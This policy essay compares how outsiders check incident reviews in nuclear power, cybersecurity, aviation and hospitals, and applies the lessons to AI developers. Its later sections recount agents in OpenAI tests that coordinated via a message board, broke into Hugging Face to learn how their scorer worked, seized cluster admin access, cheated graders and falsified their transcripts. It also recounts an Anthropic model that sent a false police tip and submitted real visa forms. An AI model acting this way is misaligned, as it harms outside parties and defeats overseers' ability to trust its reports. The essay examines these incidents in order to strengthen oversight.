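When something goes wrong at an American nuclear power plant, the company licensed to run the plant writes a review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks that review. This is the closest existing model for a law requiring AI developers to write reviews for outsiders to verify.

Operators notify the NRC immediately of the more urgent events, under a separate rule. According to NRC training material, reporting is meant to support the emergency response and to help plants learn from operating experience. The second purpose depends mainly on the Licensee Event Report, a written account that operators must submit within 60 days of discovering the event.

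The rule that governs these reports, eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, lists many reportable events. Operators must report any condition that violates their plant's technical specifications, the binding limits on how the plant may run. They must also report anything that "could have prevented" certain safety systems from working, so the duty covers near misses. It also covers events discovered up to three years after they happened.

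The report must be clear to a reader who understands nuclear plants in general but doesn't know the one involved. It must give dates and approximate times, the cause of each failure or error if known, how staff discovered it, and the manufacturer and model of each part that failed. It must assess the safety consequences, including which backup systems were available. It must also describe any planned corrective actions, mention any similar earlier events at the same plant that the operator knows of, and name someone who can answer questions. The NRC can demand further information about complex or significant events.

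An inspector could disprove many of these claims if they were false. For example, an inspector might find a similar earlier event in the plant's files that the operator had left out. The Secret Service's incident form had no comparable requirement that might have prompted staff to connect one drone with the next.

The rule is weaker in two places. An operator can write that it does not know the cause. And although it must describe "any" corrective actions it plans, it does not have to explain why if it plans none. GAO found a similar gap at the Secret Service.

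Other records partly fill that gap. Every plant runs a corrective action programme, in which staff log problems from a dripping valve to a failed safety pump. For significant problems, federal rules require the operator to determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat and document both. The NRC stations resident inspectors at each operating plant, with free access to the site. They read new entries in the corrective action system, examine some in depth and compare event reports with the plant's other records. Teams of visiting inspectors periodically assess the whole programme. The NRC publishes most of the resulting inspection reports, as well as the event reports.

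The best-known test of this system came at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. In 2001 the NRC worried that nozzles passing through the lids of some reactors might be cracking, and it pressed operators to inspect them. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, persuaded the agency to let the plant keep operating until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers examining the lid found a cavity about the size of a football. Leaking coolant containing boric acid had eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

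FirstEnergy filed its event report that spring, attributing the damage to a cracked nozzle and the acid that leaked from it. An NRC team had arrived within days of the discovery, and its own analysis agreed about the physical cause. But the plant's files showed that staff had seen signs of trouble for years. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and fine rust particles had repeatedly clogged the filters on equipment that monitored the air around the reactor. Staff had recorded these as separate maintenance problems.

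The inspectors also found that earlier documents had overstated how thoroughly workers had examined and cleaned the lid. In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine. The following year FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency before the cavity was found, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

After the discovery, outsiders could check the operator's account because they had a right to its internal files and because false statements carried penalties. But inspectors had had access to those files for years while the acid was eating through the lid. Access to records is useful only if somebody has the time to read them and understands what they mean. The NRC's own staff had seen some of the warning signs, and an NRC task force later concluded that the damage had been preventable and that the agency, the plant and the wider industry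 had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

### The board that questioned Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, read the email of senior US officials. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify that someone has logged in. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group forge that certification for almost any account on Exchange Online, the company's email service. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals.

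The Cyber Safety Review Board took up the case that August. The board, which began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, brought together government officials and private experts to review major incidents. It had no standing list of incidents it was required to examine, and the secretary of homeland security assigned it this one.

By then, outsiders already had one important piece of evidence from the State Department, which had noticed the intrusion when Microsoft had not. The department had used an alert that its staff built on a log of access to its mailboxes. It could see that log only because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence. Customers without the licence had no such record, and for most victims only Microsoft could tell that the intruders had reached them.

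On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published its explanation of how the group had obtained the key. According to The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the worlds largest companies*, the company said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the resulting "crash dump", a file of the computer's memory, had included the key without anyone noticing. The intruders had supposedly found the file later, after breaking into Microsoft's corporate network.

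The account was detailed and plausible, but Microsoft had no direct evidence for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the company had never found a crash dump containing the key, or any log showing the key leaving in one. Microsoft had only theorised that this was technically possible. It told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. At that point, it was still debating when to correct the post.

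The board kept asking, and on 5 March 2024 Microsoft wrote that it intended to publish an update "in the near future". It did so a week later. By then, customers had spent about six months reading an explanation that the company knew to be wrong. The board's report is dated 20 March. The timing suggests that the board's questions did much to prompt the correction, although Microsoft might eventually have made it anyway.

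The corrected post still contained a theory. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the company's "leading hypothesis", that mistakes let the key out of its secure environment and that the intruders then reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses by this point, including unlikely ones such as an attacker with a powerful quantum computer. The board concluded that the company did not know how or when the group had got the key, and the board did not find out either.

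The intrusion's length was also uncertain, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start, but the board heard that the first break-ins might have been earlier.

The board could still reach firm conclusions about Microsoft's security without knowing how the key was stolen, because it could compare the company with its competitors. It interviewed other large cloud companies and found that they had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage, and had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. The board judged the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate.

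Independent reports need checking too. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that Microsoft discovered on 26 June 2023 that the intruders were using the stolen key, but also that the company invalidated the key on 24 June. It doesn't explain how the invalidation could have come first. The NTSB gives the earliest time the door plug was known to be open as 10:53 in one place and 10:35 in another. Neither discrepancy affects the main findings, and readers can spot them because both bodies published detailed reports.

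The board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, and the Department of Homeland Security had unsuccessfully asked Congress to grant it. This may not have mattered much here. The board praised Microsoft for cooperating fully, and a subpoena could not have produced a log that nobody had kept. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because it was a major government supplier facing public criticism from its own customers. A company with weaker reasons could have refused, and the board would have had to report without that company's evidence.

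The board was also easy to shut down. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies, and had not published a report on it. The dismissals also left no members to ask whether Microsoft had carried out the board's recommendations.

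The NTSB and the NRC are more secure because Congress created them by statute and their members serve fixed terms. In 2025, however, President Trump removed an NTSB member and an NRC commissioner before their terms ended.

### What carries over to AI

In all three sectors, outsiders learned much from records made for other purposes. Boeing's workers photographed the plug while planning to refit the cabin. Staff at Davis-Besse wrote up the clogged filters because the filters had to be changed. The State Department was watching for intruders in general when its alert went off. People who make such records cannot know which incident the records will later help explain, so they have less reason to slant them. For OpenAI's decision of 27 June, the equivalent would be the on-call staff's messages from that day, which would be better evidence than an explanation drafted in August.

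Legal powers did not help when the records no longer existed. The cockpit audio was kept for only two hours, and Boeing's video and the logs in the Microsoft case for about 30 days. A law that lets investigators demand an AI agent's transcripts would therefore also have to require developers to keep them for a set period, long enough to cover incidents that go unnoticed for months, as the missing bolts did.

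The comparison with AI is weaker on common standards. The NTSB could treat the missing removal record as a failure because Boeing's own FAA-regulated procedures required one. Nuclear inspectors can compare an event with the plant's technical specifications. AI developers have few shared rules of this kind. The guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues offers them a common method, but they can ignore it without breaking any rule. Developers also have no agreed threshold for a control incident, an event in which an agent crosses its operator's limits without being told to. One company might therefore write a review of an event that another would close as a support ticket.

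Investigating AI is also a young profession. A metallurgist can recognize a hole that a bolt has torn through, and a second laboratory can examine the same piece of metal. Nobody can yet interpret a model's chain of thought with similar confidence. Congress could give the proposed NTSB for AI (covered in a later section) subpoena power on its first day, but the agency would still lack decades of earlier cases to learn from, and developers now employ many of the people best qualified to work there.

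The largest difference between these cases and AI incidents is where the evidence is. Boeing's door plug fell outside Portland, and investigators could recover it and examine it in their own laboratory. An AI incident may leave no evidence outside the developer's servers except some traces on a victim's servers. The Microsoft case is the closest of the three to an AI incident in this respect. Outsiders could show that the company's explanation lacked evidence, but they could not replace it with a better one.

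Unlike the NTSB, investigators of an AI incident can run the same task hundreds of times and count how often the agents misbehave, if the developer has kept the model and the test environment. For now, outsiders need the developer's permission to run such experiments on an unreleased model.

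## Candour against checking: confidential reports and legal privilege

Legal powers can force a company to hand over its records, but they may also make its staff more guarded about what they record. People who run safety programmes often worry about this, arguing that people disclose their mistakes only if disclosure won't hurt them, and that a report hurts its author if the public can read it or a court can use it. If they are right, people will disclose less in a report that anyone can check than in a confidential one, and a law that made AI developers publish their reviews would give outsiders access to less informative reviews.

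Publication and use in court do different kinds of harm, although the argument treats them as one danger. Publication can embarrass a company and drive away customers. Use in court can force it to pay damages or lead to the loss of a licence. A law can prevent use in court without preventing publication, as American aviation law partly does.

### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots had told their company, which warned its other pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

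The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the programme the following year. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts can phone the sender to clear up details. They then remove anything that would identify the people involved and add many of the reports to a public database.

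FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

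NASA has received about two million reports, so the promise evidently persuades people to write. Some probably do so mainly to protect themselves, when they suspect somebody noticed the mistake.

An outsider can check very little in these reports. NASA warns that nobody has corroborated them and that their number can't show how common a problem is. They are still useful because others can investigate the problems they describe. If thirty pilots report a confusing runway sign, for example, the FAA can inspect it.

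Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an anonymous account of agents escaping from a large security test would have few possible authors.

The immunity also does not cover accidents, which the NTSB investigates, naming the companies involved. But Congress has limited those companies' risk by barring the use of any part of the board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages. Under the board's rules, the bar covers its analysis and its finding of probable cause, but not the factual reports its investigators write during the investigation. A passenger suing Boeing over the door plug could therefore use the investigators' measurements of the bolt holes, but would have to prove what caused the accident without the NTSB's conclusions.

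The public can thus read a detailed account of an accident even though plaintiffs can use only part of it. That weakens the case for secrecy, but the NTSB does not have to rely on candour alone, since it can subpoena witnesses and examine wreckage.

Some evidence stays private even in an NTSB investigation. Under Annex 13, countries must keep cockpit recordings and witness statements for the investigation alone, unless an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to current and future investigations. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. Readers cannot compare the transcript with the recording, but parties with competing interests usually help prepare it.

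### Hospital reviews that patients cannot see

Hospitals call their post-incident reviews root cause analyses. A small team works out what contributed to a serious error and proposes changes. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required these reviews since 1997 for the most serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can prepare its analysis for a "patient safety organisation", a body that collects and advises on such reports. The analysis then becomes privileged, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, other documents that exist separately, or records that another law requires the hospital to keep or report. Patients can check what happened to them, but often cannot find out what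 the hospital concluded about the cause or what it promised to change.

Hospital reviews offer a test of whether confidentiality is enough to produce good reviews. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. The reports came from a state database and were used with the hospital's consent. The 2005 act was mostly not yet working when they were written, because its detailed rules came into force only in 2009, but New York's own law kept them confidential.

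The hospital typically gave each case to a team of six to eight people, who met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days. In 196 of the 302 cases (65%), the team proposed no change. The Secret Service left its policies unchanged after a similar share of incidents. The hospital at least recorded a verdict, though only as a stock phrase such as "standard of care met, no action needed".

The other 106 analyses proposed 499 solutions. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its results section gives 499, which fits the reported average of 4.7 per case.) The most common was training, at 20%, followed by process changes and reminders of existing policies. Safety engineers consider training and reminders weak, because people keep making mistakes however often they are reminded not to. They prefer to redesign the equipment or task so that the mistake becomes impossible or harmless.

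In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The review team wrote that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Cases of objects left inside patients kept appearing in the reports throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed each one.

These results do not show that confidentiality is useless. Kellogg and colleagues studied only one hospital and had no public reports for comparison. The hospital's staff also knew that a state regulator would read what they wrote, so they may have held back. The recurrences are weak evidence too, since a busy surgical hospital will have some retained objects even if its reviews are good. On the wider evidence, Peerally and Dixon-Woods write in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* that it "remains unclear"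 whether root cause analysis improves patient safety.

But the sponge case shows that secrecy can achieve little by itself. The team was open about the error and still had nothing useful to propose. Protection from lawsuits may make people more honest, but it doesn't give them the time, skill or authority to redesign an operating theatre.

### Who gets to read the Capital One report

Companies that suffer a data breach usually hire a forensic firm to find out how the intruders got in. American law can keep the firm's report out of a lawsuit in two ways. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts a lawyer brings in to help. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of an existing or reasonably expected lawsuit. Neither covers a report the company would have wanted anyway for business reasons.

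In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. It had kept the forensic firm Mandiant on call since 2015. After the breach it hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would provide the same services but take direction from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. The report was ready that September and later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

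Customers suing the bank asked for a copy of Mandiant's report. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2020), in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered the bank to hand it over. The judge accepted that litigation had been likely when Mandiant started work, but Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of a lawsuit. The bank had classed its payments to Mandiant under the existing contract as a "business critical" expense. The number of people who received the report was further evidence that the bank needed it for more than its legal defence.

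The bank warned that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping forensic firms on call, or to hire unfamiliar firms after a breach. The judge replied that companies could still protect a report by using a different firm, a different investigation team or a separately defined task.

In an earlier case, a California court protected a Mandiant report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian. It reasoned that if the report had mattered more for fixing the problem than for the lawsuit, Experian would have given the full version to its internal response team. Together, the two rulings give a company a legal reason to keep a report from the engineers who most need to read it.

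The order also had limited value for the public, because the plaintiffs received the report under a protective order that restricted what they could do with it. They had a strong motive to find its mistakes and could hire experts to help. But Capital One later settled for $190 million, so no trial tested Mandiant's account in open court.

### Reports that lawyers prefer not to have

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, investigated what lawyers do about this risk. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Early discussions had suggested that people would refuse to take part if they were recorded, so one of the researchers took notes instead. They then sent all the interviewees a summary of the findings and asked for corrections.

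None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged forensic firms to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of their cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. A forensic investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

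When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were also wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, the next victim's lawyer can point to the other six.

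Some lawyers said they were more likely to permit a report when the client had good security, and less likely when the findings were bad. An outsider who collected every existing report would therefore get too favourable a picture of corporate security, even if all the reports were accurate.

This is the best evidence that people write less when others can use their words against them. It also shows that writing less harms the company itself. Forensic investigators said that lawyers garbled technical advice when they relayed it orally, and that IT staff found it harder to get money for repairs without a written recommendation.

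Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is across an industry. They recruited many of the lawyers through lists of firms approved by cyber insurers, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were especially likely to discourage reports. The researchers also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and a focus on confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of the response.

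Companies also commission security assessments before anything has gone wrong, although courts rarely protect these from disclosure. Interviewees said that lawyers sometimes toned them down, and that one had asked a forensic team to leave a damning assessment in draft. But most thought that companies still commissioned them, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the small risk that a document would surface in court. Legal exposure is therefore only one influence on what people write, and they will accept some of it for a document they need.

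Companies will also accept disclosure when they have no choice. Card companies' rules require an approved investigator to examine certain breaches of payment card data and share the findings with the card industry. Target, the American retailer, ran two investigations after its 2013 breach. It accepted that plaintiffs could see the one for the card industry, but successfully claimed legal privilege for the other, which was run under its lawyers. A law requiring AI developers to submit reviews could lead them to do the same, giving the regulator a thin official review and keeping a fuller one private with their lawyers. A regulator could guard against that by asking what other analyses exist.

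### The same dispute over AI

Hoefer (2026) applies the problem to AI developers in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, published in *Tech Policy Press*. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere could use these details to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to prove what the company knew and when.

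In one of his examples, a model made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they described as a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. An honest review would have to include the dates that support their complaint.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour is a legal promise that authorities or courts will not use information against whoever reported it, or will do so only in limited ways.

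Developers already disclose some embarrassing mistakes without a safe harbour. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported this to the government itself. OpenAI published the date of its missed alert, 27 June. The companies may have disclosed these mistakes partly because they expected the facts to come out anyway, as somebody else held part of the evidence in both cases. It is harder to know what they would say about an incident that left no traces outside the company, and a safe harbour would be most useful for such incidents.

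The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can deprive people who have been harmed of evidence, to an extent that depends on what it covers. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for a company's response to a cyber incident, which would still apply if the company shared the material with regulators, insurers or auditors. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. In one version, standard software would preserve server logs and files separately from the company's own investigation, and plaintiffs would receive them. The company could then write frankly about the causes without controlling others' access to the facts.

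This is a good division for AI incidents, but the proposed privilege would also cover internal messages to technical staff during the response. It could hide what OpenAI's on-call staff wrote on 27 June when they let the test run continue. A narrower rule could protect only the analysis that a company writes after notifying the authorities, not earlier messages, alerts and transcripts.

The starting point for any deadline also matters. Pilots have ten days to report a violation after they become aware of it. Under the same rule for AI, Anthropic might have qualified for safe harbour in the Philadelphia case because it told the police soon after it discovered the tip, even though the tip had gone unnoticed for about two months. A company with poor monitoring could therefore discover incidents late and still be protected. To prevent this, lawmakers could also make protection depend on a minimum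 standard of monitoring.

They would also have to decide whom to protect. NASA's scheme mainly protects individuals, whereas the breach privilege would protect companies. An engineer who admits dismissing an alert may fear losing their job more than a lawsuit. Promising the company that its report will stay out of court does not protect the engineer's job.

### When only the regulator sees everything

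One compromise is for the company to give the full review to a regulator and a summary to the public. This keeps dangerous technical details away from attackers, and the company may write more frankly if it trusts the regulator to keep the review confidential and to punish admitted failures less than concealed ones.

The public could still check some things. Readers could compare the published summary with a victim's account and the company's earlier statements, and see whether a product had changed as promised. If the regulator published a list of the reviews it had received and their deadlines, anyone could also see which were late.

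Omissions would be much harder to find. If OpenAI had published only a summary that began on 11 July, every sentence could have been accurate, and few readers would have known to ask about the alert in June. The law could reduce this risk by specifying what a summary must contain, including the earliest sign of trouble the company has found.

For the rest, the public would have to trust the regulator, which may not read closely or press for more. One regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues about asking for breach reports only half-heartedly, because companies usually weren't writing them. A state insurance regulator had more success, since it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. New York's health department received the hospital's reports on sponges and other objects left inside patients for eight years, and new cases continued to occur.

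A regulator can make its work easier to check by publishing which records it examined, whether it interviewed staff, and where it disagreed with the company. Readers learn much less from "The developer reports that it fixed the fault" than from "Our inspectors repeated the test on 3 March and the agent could not reach the internet". An inspector general or a legislative committee could then compare such statements with the confidential file.

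Researchers could also have access to the files. Kellogg and colleagues found a pattern of weak remedies that nobody could have found from one report, and they published it without identifying any patients. There are so few AI developers that researchers might not be able to hide which company they were describing, but they could still leave out security details and employees' names.

The law could also set a date for releasing the full review, perhaps five years after the incident, when the technical details would be less useful to attackers and many legal claims would have expired. Companies would lose some of the protection that makes them candid, but a regulator approving a summary would know that readers could eventually compare it with the original.

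## What invited investigators could see at OpenAI

A company can also choose to open its records to outsiders. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in by letting METR and Redwood Research study what its agents had done. The investigators published the main terms of access and a day-by-day account of their work, so readers can see how the terms shaped the findings.

### The break-in and the invitation

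On 8 July 2026, agents that should have been working alone on OpenAI's hacking tests began leaving messages for each other on an internal server. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had used this message board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI did not notice the attack at the time. Agents later gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and their activity there set off an alert on 19 July. The alert led staff to discover the Hugging Face breach a day later.

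Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the break-in two days after the company's first public post about it. It also reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, although public pressure may have helped.

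### Seven questions about the agents

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI therefore supplied both the evidence and the main tool for the investigation.

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable because ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the task requires. The question also suited OpenAI, which could replace a faulty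 test more easily than a faulty model.

None of the seven questions covers what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates under investigation, but the investigators had no mandate to find out why on-call staff had let the run continue. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how good the company's own investigation was, and whether its planned remedies would work.

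OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the message-board server on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' scope. The period excluded the training runs in May and most of June, when agents first learned to leave each other messages, and the week after 13 July, when agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

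The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI staff decided what to supply. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The company said its own researchers could not use it either.

### What METR had asked for

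The day before the agreement, METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

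Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in METR's proposal. The agreement left out three others, which would help most in predicting the next incident: whether this incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected.

The investigators could describe only one episode from transcripts alone. To learn what the agents might have done in other circumstances, someone would need to run the research model again. An investigator could give it the same tasks without a message board, or with every task solvable, and count how many agents still tried to break out. OpenAI's technical report says that the company moved the model to restricted storage, so these experiments may still be possible if OpenAI allows them or a law requires it to.

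### What OpenAI could strike out

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. When it removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions the statement mentions.

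This arrangement gave readers some protection, because OpenAI could delete a fact but could not make the investigators sign a false statement. If OpenAI had insisted on leaving out something important without saying so, the investigators would have had to change the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. But the investigators decided what counted as important, and they could not vouch for evidence they had never received.

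The redactions the report mentions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure what the agent meant. They left out one passage, in which an agent seemed to doubt whether its plan would work, because the passage was not among the thirty and was too ambiguous to paraphrase.

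Readers cannot check a paraphrase without seeing the original words. A regulator or second research group with access to the private report could check it without publishing any more of the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI received six drafts of the investigators' report between 1 and 21 August. It asked for redactions and for changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of these. Because OpenAI did not show them its own report, they could not point out where the two accounts disagreed.

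### What each visit changed

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with a partial reconstruction of the message board and about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the final day, they received the full set of 1.2 million message-board entries, many of which were fragments of larger files. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

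On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for wider data, but offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect everything. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask how it had put the existing data together.

During that second visit, the investigators discovered that many transcripts were missing. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

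OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it instead supplied the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test and estimated that the agents in this larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts still had small gaps.

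On their third visit, the investigators learned from the extra transcripts that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the next section examines. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would probably not have learned either fact from the investigators.

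OpenAI deserves credit for checking its selection, confirming that it was inadequate and supplying a better one within days. But the investigators could measure the gap only because the message board gave them a second record of the same events. With transcripts alone, they might never have known that they were missing most of the activity.

### Where the two reports agree

Wijk and colleagues focused on about a week of agent behaviour, which they described in detail. OpenAI's report covered events from the spring to late July, including the intrusion into the company's own systems. It also covered the company's response, possible causes in training and plans to prevent a recurrence.

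The reports agree on who did what and when. Both identify the unreleased research model as the main source of the attack and say that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part. Both say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, and that agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose data early the next day and were running commands on them by that afternoon. Both also found that the agents often tried to fool automated scorers but showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

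This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be. Both reports rely mainly on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. The outside investigators also had to estimate when each agent had acted, and they tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The agreement between the reports makes it less likely that OpenAI badly misread its records, but the reports could also agree if OpenAI had left a relevant record out of both investigations.

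### Where they differ

The reports differ about why agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when new agents were joining fastest. It classified 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they warned that the two motives were often hard to separate.

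OpenAI's summary of its own report comes closer to the investigators' view. According to the summary, most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would reject it, which led many to keep attacking. If agents only wanted solutions, OpenAI could prevent such attacks by making the solutions harder to find, but that would do little to stop an agent that already had the answer and wanted to know how to get credit for it.

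OpenAI and the investigators also appear to contradict each other about tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing only what it had seen in training. The investigators could have asked OpenAI which explanation was correct if they had read its report before publication.

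The reports also give reason to question the test scores. If 30–40% of ExploitGym's 898 targets are impossible to attack as specified, at least 269 tasks should have no legitimate solution. Yet OpenAI counted only 198 that its models had never solved. The estimate may be too high or may not apply to the whole set. But models may also have received credit for some tasks they solved by cheating, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its answer. If so, some of OpenAI's past results on the test overstate its models' hacking ability.

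### What only OpenAI says

Outsiders have little besides OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack. The technical report describes agents leaving each other messages from 12 May and reaching the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team noticed examples of both around that time. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

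OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If so, on-call staff had known about the board since the alert of 27 June, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. An outsider could test this by reading the on-call team's messages and asking who had received them. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, but the investigators were not there to find out what managers had known.

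OpenAI also describes its responsibility differently in its two publications. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should" have. OpenAI admits a mistake only in the summary. The difference may be due to careless editing, but readers cannot tell which version better reflects what OpenAI found. The company says it is still reviewing how staff handled the signals.

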